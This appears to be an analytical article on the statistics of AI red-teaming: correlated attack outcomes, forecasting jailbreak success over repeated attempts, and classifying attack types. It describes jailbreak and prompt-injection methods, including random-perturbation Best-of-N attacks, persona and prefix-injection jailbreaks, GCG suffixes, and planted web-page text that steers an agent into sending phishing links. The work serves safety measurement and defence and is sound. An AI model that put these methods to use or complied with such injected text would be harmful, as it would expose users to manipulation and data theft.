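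Anthropic's Claude 2 figures show how a failure rate per prompt can leave the rate per response uncertain. Four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, produced at least one harmful response in five tries. If all five responses to each of those four prompts were harmful, meaning that responses to the same prompt were perfectly correlated, the rate per response would also be 1.2%. If each of the four prompts produced only one harmful response, about what one would expect if responses were independent, the rate would be 0.24%. According to Kaur, the report mentions that about half the responses were affected in one of the four cases, which narrows the rate per response to between roughly 0.3% and 1.1% (own calculations). Publishing the total number of harmful responses would have given the exact rate.

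A multilevel model estimates the variation at these levels together. It gives each type its own success rate and treats these rates as draws from a common distribution, then does the same for templates within types and prompts within templates. The fewer attempts a type has, the more the model moves its estimate away from its own results and toward the average of the other types, which is called partial pooling.

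*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) applies such a model to red-teaming. It analyses 20,812 simulated attacks and the responses to them to test whether features of the red-teamers' instructions, such as length or the use of examples, affect how often attacks succeed. The model allows for differences between risk domains, instruction templates and target models, so that a template that happens to do well doesn't make its length or examples look effective.

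### How large the correction has been

Most measurements of the correction come from tests of ability, where researchers have long grouped related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated clustered standard errors, which account for how similarly a model scores on questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

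Squaring these ratios gives the design effects. If the groups are equal in size, these imply a ρ of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. DROP's 9,622 questions are worth roughly 1,030 independent ones (own calculations). MGSM is the closest of the three to a red-teaming test, because attackers also translate one request into many languages, but correct answers in maths may not be correlated to the same degree as successful attacks. The calculation is no obstacle to routine use, because *evalci* (2026), a free software library, implements clustered errors for AI tests. Every routine in it is decades old, according to its documentation paper.

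Whether the correction widens or narrows an interval depends on whether the interval is for new problems or the ones already tested. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. About 80% of the time, a model either solved a problem on all five runs or failed on all five, and the median ρ was 0.744. Counting every run as an independent trial made the 95% intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. For performance on the same 99 problems, the intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because differences between problems add no uncertainty when the set is fixed. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval for new problems by only 14%.

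NIST draws the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on similar questions in general. Using 22 models and three benchmarks, it compares several methods with the common practice of averaging the score on each question and dividing the standard deviation by √n. That practice gave much wider intervals than necessary for the fixed benchmark. Its intervals were valid for similar questions in general, but running more trials per question narrowed them, and a multilevel model, which requires more assumptions, narrowed them further.

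The largest correction came from a test with very few groups. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) used *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, to fit a Bayesian multilevel model to 8,025 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two domains, coding and reasoning. They describe the conventional error bars for each domain as much narrower than the model's intervals, but most of the difference arises because the bars show one standard error and the intervals cover 95%. A conventional 95% interval for coding would run from 44% to 50%, almost the same as the model's 44% to 49% (own calculation).

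The overall score, averaged over all answers, is about 78%, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point (own calculation). It is that high because most of the questions were about reasoning, where the model scored 84%, compared with 47% for coding. The multilevel model estimates the overall score at about 65%, midway between the two domains, with an interval running from the bottom of the coding range to the top of the reasoning range. Thousands of answers in two domains provide little information about the score in a third, for the same reason that Test A's 1,000 attempts provide little information about a second attack type. With just two domains, the width of the interval also depends heavily on the prior.

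*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later paper using the same software, found that methods that ignore the grouping gave biased estimates of performance and could show differences between models that were not real. Resampling whole groups of results accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed considerably with the amount of data. In tests of AI agents, the multilevel model's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

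### Choosing ρ when nothing has failed

None of these methods can estimate ρ from Test A or Test B. Correlation appears as differences in success rate between types, and a clean run shows no such differences. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a beta-binomial model to goals instead of types by choosing the values of α and β that make the observed counts most probable. After a clean run, the best-fitting success rate is zero, and every value of ρ then fits equally well. A Bayesian multilevel model would still produce an estimate, but almost entirely from the prior.

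One remedy is to take ρ from an earlier model that did fail. Testers can divide the actual variance of the success rates across attack types by the variance that independent attempts would produce, which gives the design effect. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does this for repeated verdicts by AI judges and warns against mixing unlike groups. When it pooled correct and incorrect answers, two judges' verdicts seemed far more correlated than the others', but the difference vanished when it treated the two groups separately. Pooling easy and hard goals, or several models, would similarly exaggerate the correlation within attack types.

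Estimates from small pilots are also rough. When Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict ρ for the other half, the average error was about 0.1. If the true ρ were 0.1, errors of up to that size would put Test B's bound anywhere from 0.30% to 1.4% (own calculation).

An earlier model may also be a poor guide because the developer has usually tried to fix its failures. Suppose each of 20 types of attack worked on 20% of attempts against the old model, so that ρ was 0. If the developer then blocks 19 of them completely and misses one, the average success rate falls to 1%, but ρ rises to about 0.19 (own calculation). Fixing failures type by type tends to concentrate the remaining ones in a few types, so a value of ρ from before the fixes may well be too low.

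Testers could also estimate similarity from the attacks themselves. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) breaks each jailbreak into its component techniques, ignores the components that all the jailbreaks share, and measures how much each pair overlaps in the rest. It uses these overlaps in place of ρ to calculate an effective sample size, which falls to 1 when all the jailbreaks have the same components. This method can be used even when all the attacks have the same outcome. But two attacks with no components in common may still exploit the same weakness, and the overlap would then understate the correlation.

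Without a reliable estimate of ρ, testers can report the bound for a range of correlations, as in the table above, or choose the highest failure rate they would accept and calculate how low ρ must be to meet it. If the limit is an average of 1% over the population of types, and the Beta distribution describes that population reasonably well, Test B meets the limit as long as ρ is below about 0.13. Test A meets it only if ρ is below about 0.007 (own calculations). A reader who doubts that attempts of the same type are this close to independent has no reason to accept Test A as evidence that the average is below 1%.

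## What happens to the failure rate when an attacker keeps trying?

An attacker who can retry needs only one success, so a model that resists nearly every attempt may still fail in the end. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, reports that prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p on every goal, ASR@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 4.7%, that gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100 (own calculations). The first figure is close to Anthropic's, but the second is far higher, probably because p differs between goals. The attacker achieves the easy goals early, and the remaining goals are harder than average.

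### Why the curve slows down

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that resends a request with small random changes, such as altered letters or capitals, until one version gets through. On most models, the negative logarithm of ASR@k, the share of goals reached within k attempts, fell as a power of k. Once the attacker has reached most goals, this value nearly equals the share not yet reached, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides that remaining share by about the same factor.

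This is puzzling because, for any single goal, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed the exponential pattern for each goal in the Best-of-N data, which covered 159 harmful requests, and explained how the average across goals can behave differently.

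After k attempts, the attacker has reached nearly all goals whose success rate per attempt is well above 1/k, and hardly any whose rate is well below it. The share of goals still unbroken is therefore roughly the share with a rate below 1/k. If the share of goals with a rate below p is proportional to p^b when p is small, the unbroken share falls as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this power law appears only if the rates near zero are distributed in this way. After many attempts, the unbroken share therefore depends almost entirely on the goals with the lowest success rates, which a short test measures least accurately.

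Llama 3 8B was an exception, since the attack's success rate against it rose faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on all 159 requests within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the increase.

Researchers still disagree about how general the power law is. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the success rate grows polynomially, and slowly, without prompt injection and exponentially with it. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, and argues that the switch to exponential growth occurs because the datasets are small. Any finite list of breakable goals has a hardest one, and once the attacker has made many more attempts than that goal usually requires, the share of goals still unbroken shrinks exponentially. A curve from 159 goals can therefore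 depart from a power law at the end even if a curve from a longer list would still follow one.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testers often can't afford as many attempts as an attacker can make. Feng, Liu and colleagues developed a forecasting method called SABER for this situation in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the success rates of different goals follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, the same family that the beta-binomial model uses for attack types. Averaging (1 − p)ᴺ over that distribution gives the share of goals still unbroken after N attempts:

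1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large N, the right-hand side is close to a constant times N^(−α). Dividing the formula at N attempts by the same formula at a smaller number n removes the constant:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

A tester makes n attempts on each goal and counts the successes. The tester then finds the α and β that make those counts most probable, and puts α and the measured ASR@n into the second formula.

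When Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini with random letter changes and used the same model as the judge, ASR@200 was 76.3%, leaving 23.7% of goals unbroken. Their fitted α was 0.31, so increasing the attempts fivefold, from 200 to 1,000, should divide the unbroken share by 5^0.31, or 1.65. That leaves 14.4% of goals unbroken and gives a forecast of 85.6% for ASR@1000 (own calculation). The measured value was 88.6%.

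Feng and colleagues tested the method on the same selection of 159 requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They collected 10,000 responses per request to establish the true curves, then forecast ASR@1000 from 100 of those responses drawn at random. The forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. The introduction of the February 2026 revision gives this error as 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 errors in the results table (own calculation).

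The baseline method was off by 12.04 points. It treats each goal's observed success rate as the true rate p, computes 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ for each goal, and averages the results. It therefore counts a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. But a goal with a true rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, and 1,000 attempts would almost certainly break it (own calculation). SABER avoids this error by using the other goals to infer how many goals with no observed successes have a low but nonzero success rate. It still underestimates more often than it overestimates, and its largest error was an underestimate of about six points.

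For a fixed total number of attempts, spreading them over many goals helps, but only up to a limit. With about 800 attempts, the average error was 3.46 points for 20 attempts on each of 40 goals, 2.98 for ten on each of 80, and 3.42 for five on each of 159.

The evidence is limited to two target models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, which were much easier to break than the best-defended models. Feng and colleagues left out the most expensive models because of cost. ASR@1000 was above 70% in all 12 combinations. The results would be very different for a model on which 100 attempts per goal produced two or three successes in total, and α would be very uncertain.

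### An attack can be weaker at first and stronger later

Feng and colleagues report a case in which the attack with the lower success rate at one attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts. Their fitted values for GPT-4.1-mini show how such a reversal comes about. The first two percentage columns below are own calculations from those values, and the last two are from the paper:

| Attack | α | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 1,000 attempts, forecast | 1,000 attempts, measured |
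|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that it appends to the request | 0.15 | 23% | 48% | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| Random letter changes | 0.31 | 13% | 50% | 82.5% | 88.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite the request | 0.72 | 15% | 68% | 97.9% | 98.4% |

ADV-LLM either works quickly on a goal or hardly works at all, so it has the highest success rate on a single attempt and the lowest after 1,000 attempts. Random letter changes seldom work on any one attempt, but fewer goals are nearly immune to them. A developer who ranked these attacks by single-attempt success would rank second the one that is most dangerous when an attacker keeps trying.

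A larger α means the unbroken share shrinks faster. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes the risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite. Random letter changes would need about 14,000 attempts per goal to break 95% of goals under that formula, and ADV-LLM would need tens of millions (own calculations).

These curves all describe an attacker who keeps pursuing the same goal. An attacker who would accept any harmful response can instead pick a new goal at random for each attempt, and then the simple formula applies again, with p equal to the average rate. Feng and colleagues derive both cases. With random letter changes, 15 attempts have about a 50% chance of at least one success if they all pursue one goal, but an 87% chance if each goal is chosen at random (own calculation). ASR@k therefore understates the risk from attackers who don't care which rule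 the model breaks.

### Sending the same prompt again

An attacker may succeed by repeating the same prompt, because the model's responses vary randomly. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, sent four open models 100 unaltered harmful requests from each of four collections. Averaged over the 16 combinations of model and collection, 45% of requests produced at least one harmful response with 16 responses per request, 70% with 64 and 96.5% (own calculation) with 1,024. The most resistant combination was Llama 2 7B on the AdvBench requests, at 9% with 16 responses, 18% with 64 and 73% with 1,024. Some of the rise from 18% to 73% may come from errors by the judge, since each extra response is another chance for it to label a harmless response as harmful.

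Hajra and colleagues also found a way to search that takes less computation. Their method generates the first 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of 1,024 responses. It keeps a smaller set that differ in meaning and to which the model assigns high probability, continues those, and repeats the selection until 16 complete responses remain. The attack succeeded on 83% of requests on average with these 16 responses, against 45% with 16 ordinary responses. The method needs control over how the model generates text and access to its internal states, so it suits open models. The number of completed responses understates the attacker's effort, because the method also generates and discards about 1,000 partial ones.

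Broadwater used repeated prompts to measure reliability under ordinary use. After the three-response comparison, he sampled each prompt again, up to 100 times, and found that most estimates settled only after about 20 to 50 responses. Some models with similar benchmark scores differed up to twofold in how often they failed. He describes the estimated failure probability as rising with the number of samples before it settles. The share of prompts that have failed at least once must rise with more samples, but the share of harmful responses shouldn't rise on average, because even three responses estimate it without bias.

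Whether the attacker should repeat one wording or try new ones depends on how much the wording matters. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful Best-of-N prompts again 100 times each, text prompts produced another harmful response only 30% of the time, image prompts 25% and audio prompts 15%. They concluded that the attack exploits randomness in the system rather than finding reliable wordings. But a prompt that has worked once still seems much better than a fresh one, since Schaeffer and colleagues note that for most of the models they studied, no goal had a single-attempt success rate above about 1% or 10%.

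Suppose that one wording in ten works on 30% of tries and the others never work. An attacker who uses a new wording every time succeeds on 3% of attempts on average and has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once (own calculations), though both would report their result as ASR@100.

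For this reason, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the N attempts differ. Either the attack or the target has to contain some randomness. Sending a fixed prompt 1,000 times to a model that always returns the same answer amounts to one attempt. The paper recommends counting the distinct responses for each goal and dividing by N. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A high ratio rules out copies, but 1,000 refusals in different words would also produce one.

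### How forecasts go wrong

All of these forecasts depend on the distribution of success rates near zero, where testers have the least data. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured such a distribution by having GPT-4o write 384 attacks and trying each one 50 times against a simulated application that also ran on GPT-4o. Most attacks had success rates near zero, but a separate group succeeded much more often. They suggest modelling the success rates with a mixture of Beta distributions, because a single Beta distribution would not capture both groups.

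Even 50 tries per attack reveal little about the group with success rates near zero, because an attack that works on 1% of tries will more often than not fail all 50 times and look the same as one that never works. Trying each attack only once would not reveal the two groups, because the expected success rate is the average over both.

SABER's single Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the fit was borderline or too many goals had rates close to 0 or 1. Feng and colleagues also describe a version that allows for goals that can never be broken, so its curve levels off below 100%.

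That version may fit the Opus 4.5 figures better. A Beta distribution that matches the rates at one and ten attempts predicts 85% at 100 attempts, well above the 63.0% that Anthropic reported. If 63% of goals were breakable, each with a 7.5% chance per attempt, and the other 37% were unbreakable, the rates at one, ten and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63% (own calculations). These are close to the reported rates, even though the assumption is crude.

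The match doesn't show that the remaining goals are safe. If each attempt at them had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, instead of none, the results for the first 100 attempts would be almost the same. But after 10,000 attempts, the attacker would have reached 86% of goals instead of 63% (own calculation). The published rates aren't enough to tell which is the case.

Extrapolation can also underestimate the failure rate. A Beta distribution that matches the rates for Llama 2 7B at 16 and 64 responses predicts 37% at 1,024, about half the measured 73% (own calculation). Neither example is a fair test of SABER, which fits the counts for every goal rather than two averages. But both show that a smooth curve through the early points may be badly wrong at about ten times as many responses.

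Other methods rely less on fitting one curve to all the goals. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of responses before the first unsafe one as a survival time. A prompt that has produced nothing unsafe when testing stops is like a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends. The method gives a lower bound on how many responses a given prompt is likely to produce before an unsafe one, which is more useful than an average when the concern is that particular prompt. Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast rare behaviours with extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. This approach extrapolates from the largest values in a sample, which makes sense when one input that is unusually likely to cause a failure could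 matter more than thousands of typical ones. It still assumes that the tail of the distribution continues in the same way beyond the data.

### More of the same attack

Test A provides no starting point for any of these curves, because a run with no successful attacks leaves α undetermined. A tester can still estimate the chance of at least one success in another 1,000 attempts. If all attempts share a single success rate, that chance is 50% with a uniform prior and 29% with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior (own calculations). An attacker who repeated Test A would therefore have a reasonable chance of finding a failure the testers missed.

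Even when there are enough successes for a good forecast, the forecast applies only to further attempts with the same attack on goals like those tested. In the table above, the target, goals and judge were the same for all three attacks, yet α ranged from 0.15 to 0.72. A tester who had used only ADV-LLM would have forecast that 1,000 attempts would break GPT-4.1-mini on 70% of goals. That was nearly right for ADV-LLM, but Jailbreak-R1 broke the model on 98% of goals with the same number of attempts.

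## How can one tell whether two attacks are of different kinds?

Testers usually have to decide which attacks count as separate types before they have results, and the decision changes the bound they report. Suppose a team rewords the fiction attack 20 times, makes 50 attempts with each wording, and finds no failures. If the team counts the wordings as 20 types and assumes a ρ of 0.1, it reports Test B's upper bound of 0.86%. But if all 20 wordings exploit the same weakness, the team has only repeated Test A, and the bound should be 6.9%.

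The test data may not reveal the mistake, even when some attacks succeed. Suppose fiction works on 20% of attempts, whatever the wording. The 20 supposed types will then have nearly equal success rates, so the team will estimate that ρ is close to 0. It will conclude that it has measured the average over all attack types very precisely, when it has measured only the rate for fiction.

To tell kinds of attack apart, researchers have looked at how attackers build the text, how similar the texts are, where the attacks succeed, and what they change inside the model.

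### Sorting attacks by technique

In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present PIAtlas, a taxonomy that classifies prompt injections only by how the attacker builds the text, not by what the attacker wants or how the text reaches the model. Its six classes, which contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, correspond to six things an attacker can change while keeping the request the same: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a filter can read it, the reason given for complying, the situation the text presents to the model, and the form of the response. For example, an attacker who claims in ordinary prose to be the user's boss is using social engineering, but formatting the same claim to look like a system message moves it to a different class, structural spoofing.

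Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 8,663 attack templates, and the first author labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels had an agreement score of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement. The categories are therefore clear enough for a model and one of their designers to apply them in much the same way. Damianakis and Psounis did not test whether attacks in the same category tend to succeed or fail together.

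The number of types also depends on how finely one counts. Of the labelled templates, 4,663 came from 13 benchmarks, and the median one combined three techniques from two classes. Counting each distinct combination as a type gives 631 types, while counting techniques gives 34 and counting classes gives six. *AI Security Leaderboard* has 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which combine into more than 100 million variants. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers, so a tester who treats ciphers as one type would count at most ten types.

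Names are an even worse guide. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) found 29 names for one attack, GCG, across 376 papers.

### How much of a taxonomy the benchmarks cover

Iyer and colleagues, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also used a taxonomy to audit public benchmarks. They had a language model extract attacks from 932 papers and arranged 507 attack types in a grid. Its four rows are the attacker's targets: bypassing safety training, hijacking a system or its tools, stealing information, and disrupting a service. Its six columns are techniques, each defined by the defence it gets around. Three benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover at most six of the 24 cells, two of them only partly. Three more benchmarks cover no additional cells, and none of the six benchmarks tests service disruption.

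The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight. The covered cells contain about 80% of the attack types in the taxonomy, because researchers have studied those cells most. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure, arguing that a cell with more attack types has been studied more but isn't necessarily more dangerous. Their argument is reasonable, but treating all cells as equally important is also a choice.

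The boundaries between cells are also uncertain. Two annotators classified the same 115 attacks and chose the same cell for 86% of them. Two benchmarks test stealing information through planted instructions, which is one of the six covered cells, but none of the 507 attack types falls in that cell.

Iyer and colleagues also report that the three benchmarks have no cells in common. HarmBench shares none with the other two, but the paper's own table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells. Under PIAtlas's labels, however, 89% of AgentDojo's templates use social engineering and none of InjecAgent's do. Whether these two benchmarks test different kinds of attack therefore depends on the classification scheme.

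A benchmark can also contain very few examples of a class of attack. Damianakis and Psounis found obfuscation, which makes text harder for filters to read, in 5% of the benchmark templates but in 69% of a sample from a contest in which people attacked a defended email assistant.

### Measuring the distance between texts

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Testers can use it to measure how alike two attacks are without agreeing on a list of techniques. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), converts the similarities among n attacks into an effective number of different attacks. The similarities form an n × n matrix with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing this matrix by n gives eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ that add up to 1, and the score is

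Vendi score = exp[−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ)]

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes a measure of diversity that runs from 1, when all n attacks are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common.

If two fiction attacks have a similarity of 0.9, and a translated request has a similarity of 0 to both, the eigenvalues are 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033, and the score is 2.2. If the tester rewrites one of the fiction attacks until their similarity falls to 0.5, the score rises to 2.7, although there are still only two techniques (own calculations).

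The Vendi score is also a poor substitute for the number of independent types. Twenty wordings with a similarity of 0.5 between every pair have a Vendi score of 8.1, but the design-effect formula with a correlation of 0.5 gives an effective number of only 1.9 (own calculations).

More fundamentally, embeddings capture topic and wording as well as technique. Damianakis and Psounis removed the attacker's request from their 4,663 benchmark templates, embedded the remaining text, grouped the embeddings into 33 clusters, and compared the clusters with the PIAtlas labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, an ordinary embedding scored 0.36, lower than the 0.40 from simply grouping the templates by benchmark. Instructing the embedding model to represent how each prompt was built raised the score to 0.51. Even then, pairs of templates that used identical techniques but came from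 different benchmarks shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs.

Some diversity measures are designed to count topics. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) accepts a successful prompt as new if it shares few enough word pairs with earlier ones, then counts topics by clustering the prompts' embeddings. The fiction attack, reworded for each of 50 topics, could therefore count as 50 different attacks.

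Whether one set of attacks appears more varied than another can depend on the measure used. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two methods of generating prompt injections. Their general diversity scores were almost equal, at 0.23 and 0.21, but their style diversity scores were 0.78 and 0.56.

Text distance is even less reliable as a reward for an automated attacker, because the attacker can increase it by making surface edits to a prompt while keeping the same technique. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a paper on automated prompt injection, cites Wen and colleagues (2025) for the finding that such edits can inflate these distances.

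### Comparing where attacks succeed

Testers can also compare the results of two attacks instead of their text. They try both attacks on the same goals and calculate the correlation between their success rates across goals. A high correlation means that the second attack mostly succeeds on goals where the first one does too. They can also calculate the correlation across models, to see whether a model that resists one attack usually resists the other. This is more relevant to Tests A and B, where the question is how far resistance to one type of attack predicts resistance to the rest.

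*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) provides data for a rough version of this calculation. It reports the success rates of 13 jailbreak types on four open models, using the same 352 harmful requests. Two of the types give the model an immoral persona, and their success rates had a correlation of 0.93 across the four models. The more successful of these two had a correlation of −0.73 with prefix injection, which dictates how the response must begin (own calculations). This suggests that the two persona attacks are of one kind and prefix injection is of another, though four models are far too few to be sure.

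A high correlation may also mean only that some targets are weak against every attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* compares 1,000 random combinations of its building blocks with 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one of five risk domains. Against Grok 4.5, the red-teamer's set produced 385 universal jailbreaks and the random set produced 63. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 231 and 18. Across the ten model-domain pairs, the two sets' average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. *AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that the red-teamer had made attacks on the same weak points more effective instead of finding new weak points.

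That may be right, but averages over hundreds of attacks can't show whether individual attacks overlap. If Grok's safeguards were weak in one domain, two unrelated attacks would both do well there. Subtracting each target's average success rate removes this effect, and the remaining correlation shows which attacks resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. In Ball and colleagues' data, subtracting each model's average over the 13 types leaves the correlation between the two persona attacks at 0.91 and moves the other pair's to −0.92 (own calculations).

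Small samples make similar attacks look different. If differences between goals account for 30% of the variance in outcomes, and testers make five attempts per goal, two identical attacks will correlate at only about 0.68 (own calculation).

The method also requires some attacks to succeed. *AI Security Leaderboard* calculates its correlation only for Grok and Gemini, because neither set of attacks produced a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

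### Looking inside the model

If two attacks exploit the same weakness, they might change the model's internal activity in the same way. Ball and colleagues tested this by recording activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For each jailbreak type, they averaged the difference between a request's activations with and without the jailbreak. These averages, called jailbreak vectors, pointed in broadly similar directions for very different attacks. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

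They then took jailbreaks that had worked and subtracted one type's vector from the model's activations as it answered. Subtracting any of these vectors left at most 14% of the jailbreaks working on average, while subtracting a random vector of the same size left 57% to 71%. On three of the models, the vector from GCG, an attack that appends meaningless strings, stopped every jailbreak tested, including those written in ordinary prose.

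Other studies of model internals also found similar effects across different attacks. *JailbreakLens* (2024) found that every strategy it tested weakened the components that signal refusal and strengthened those that signal agreement, though to different degrees. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) found a consistent shift in activations across different jailbreaks.

Any successful jailbreak has to stop the model from refusing, so we should expect some similarity even between different types of jailbreak. These results therefore don't establish that nearly all jailbreaks are one type, which would make Test A almost as informative as Test B. Two attacks can produce the same internal change by different routes, and a developer may have blocked only one of them. In two of Ball and colleagues' models, the more successful persona attack and prefix injection produced similar changes in activations.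 Yet across all four models, that persona attack did worst on the model where prefix injection did best. The similarity was less clear in the other two models, so attacks that share a mechanism in one model may not share it in another.

This evidence comes from small models released by early 2024. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have, and it misses any separate filter that blocks a request before the model answers.

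### Which definition to use for an estimate

When estimating a failure rate, testers can judge whether two attacks are of different kinds by how well success with one predicts success with the other. If two attacks always succeed and fail together, using both adds little, even if their names, wording or techniques differ. Attacks with nearly unrelated results should count separately, even if they share a label. Labels are useful for planning because testers have to choose their attacks before they have results. Once some attacks have succeeded, testers can merge types whose outcomes closely match.

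After a clean run, testers would have to borrow the pattern of outcomes from another model, as they would for ρ. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) gives some reason to think this could work. The researchers applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and drew ten responses to each resulting prompt from 20 open models. How well a prompt worked on one model helped predict whether it would succeed on another. The prediction was never poor for pairs of models that represented harmless prompts in very similar ways. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests also made jailbreaks transfer better between them.

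A developer could therefore group attack types by their results on a weaker model that resembles the one under test. But extra filters or past fixes on the stronger model could make the grouping wrong, so it is safer to report the bound for more than one grouping. For example, treating Test B's 20 types as five, with 200 attempts each, raises the upper bound at a ρ of 0.1 from 0.86% to 2.1% (own calculation).

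## What do experiments find when variety is set against repetition?

Few experiments have tested the same model both by persisting with one attack and by trying many. In the two that allow a direct comparison, persisting with one attack had the higher success rate, but trying many uncovered more weaknesses.

### Refining one attack or sweeping a taxonomy

Damianakis and Psounis built an automated attacker, AutoPI, around their PIAtlas taxonomy of prompt injections. They ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tools. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In one, the user asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The attacker has planted text on the article's web page to make the agent send that colleague a phishing link. A program checks whether the attacker achieved the goal.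 The main target, an open model called Qwen3.6-35B, faced 949 scenarios.

AutoPI's search methods include persisting with one attack and varying the attack. To persist, it takes the attack that comes with AgentDojo, called the seed, and rewrites it up to 600 times in the same style. A judge model diagnoses each failure, and the diagnosis guides the next rewrite. To vary the attack, AutoPI tries the seed once, writes an attack for each of 132 sub-techniques in the taxonomy, and then makes up to three more attempts with each sub-technique that failed, for at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts. Both methods stop at the first success in a scenario.

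With up to 529 attempts per scenario, refining the seed broke 67.0% of scenarios and sweeping the taxonomy broke 42.9%. The unaltered seed broke 10.4%. But the successful attacks from the sweep used 31 of the taxonomy's 34 techniques, while those from refining the seed used only 20. The 949 scenarios are not independent, because they combine only 97 user tasks with different goals, but that probably doesn't explain the gap of 24 percentage points between refining and sweeping.

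The sweep scored lower because it gave each sub-technique at most four attempts. With one attempt per sub-technique, it broke 24.4% of scenarios using 26 techniques. Allowing three more attempts per sub-technique raised the rate to 42.9% but added only five techniques.

Persistence helped most on the hardest part of the benchmark, the 560 office scenarios. The unaltered seed broke only three of them, while refining the seed broke 55% and the sweep broke 22% (own calculations from the published rates). On the other scenarios, the two strategies were much closer, at 87% for refining and 74% for the sweep.

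The two runs together broke 670 scenarios. Refining the seed broke about 647 of these, so the sweep added only about 23 (own calculation). Variety therefore revealed many more ways to break the model, but hardly any more scenarios in which it could be broken.

The extra techniques matter when the developer tries to fix the model. Almost all (99%) of the refined seed's successes still used at least one of the seed's five techniques, so training the model to resist those five might stop most of those attacks. The sweep's successes depended less on any one technique, and no technique appeared in more than 72% of them.

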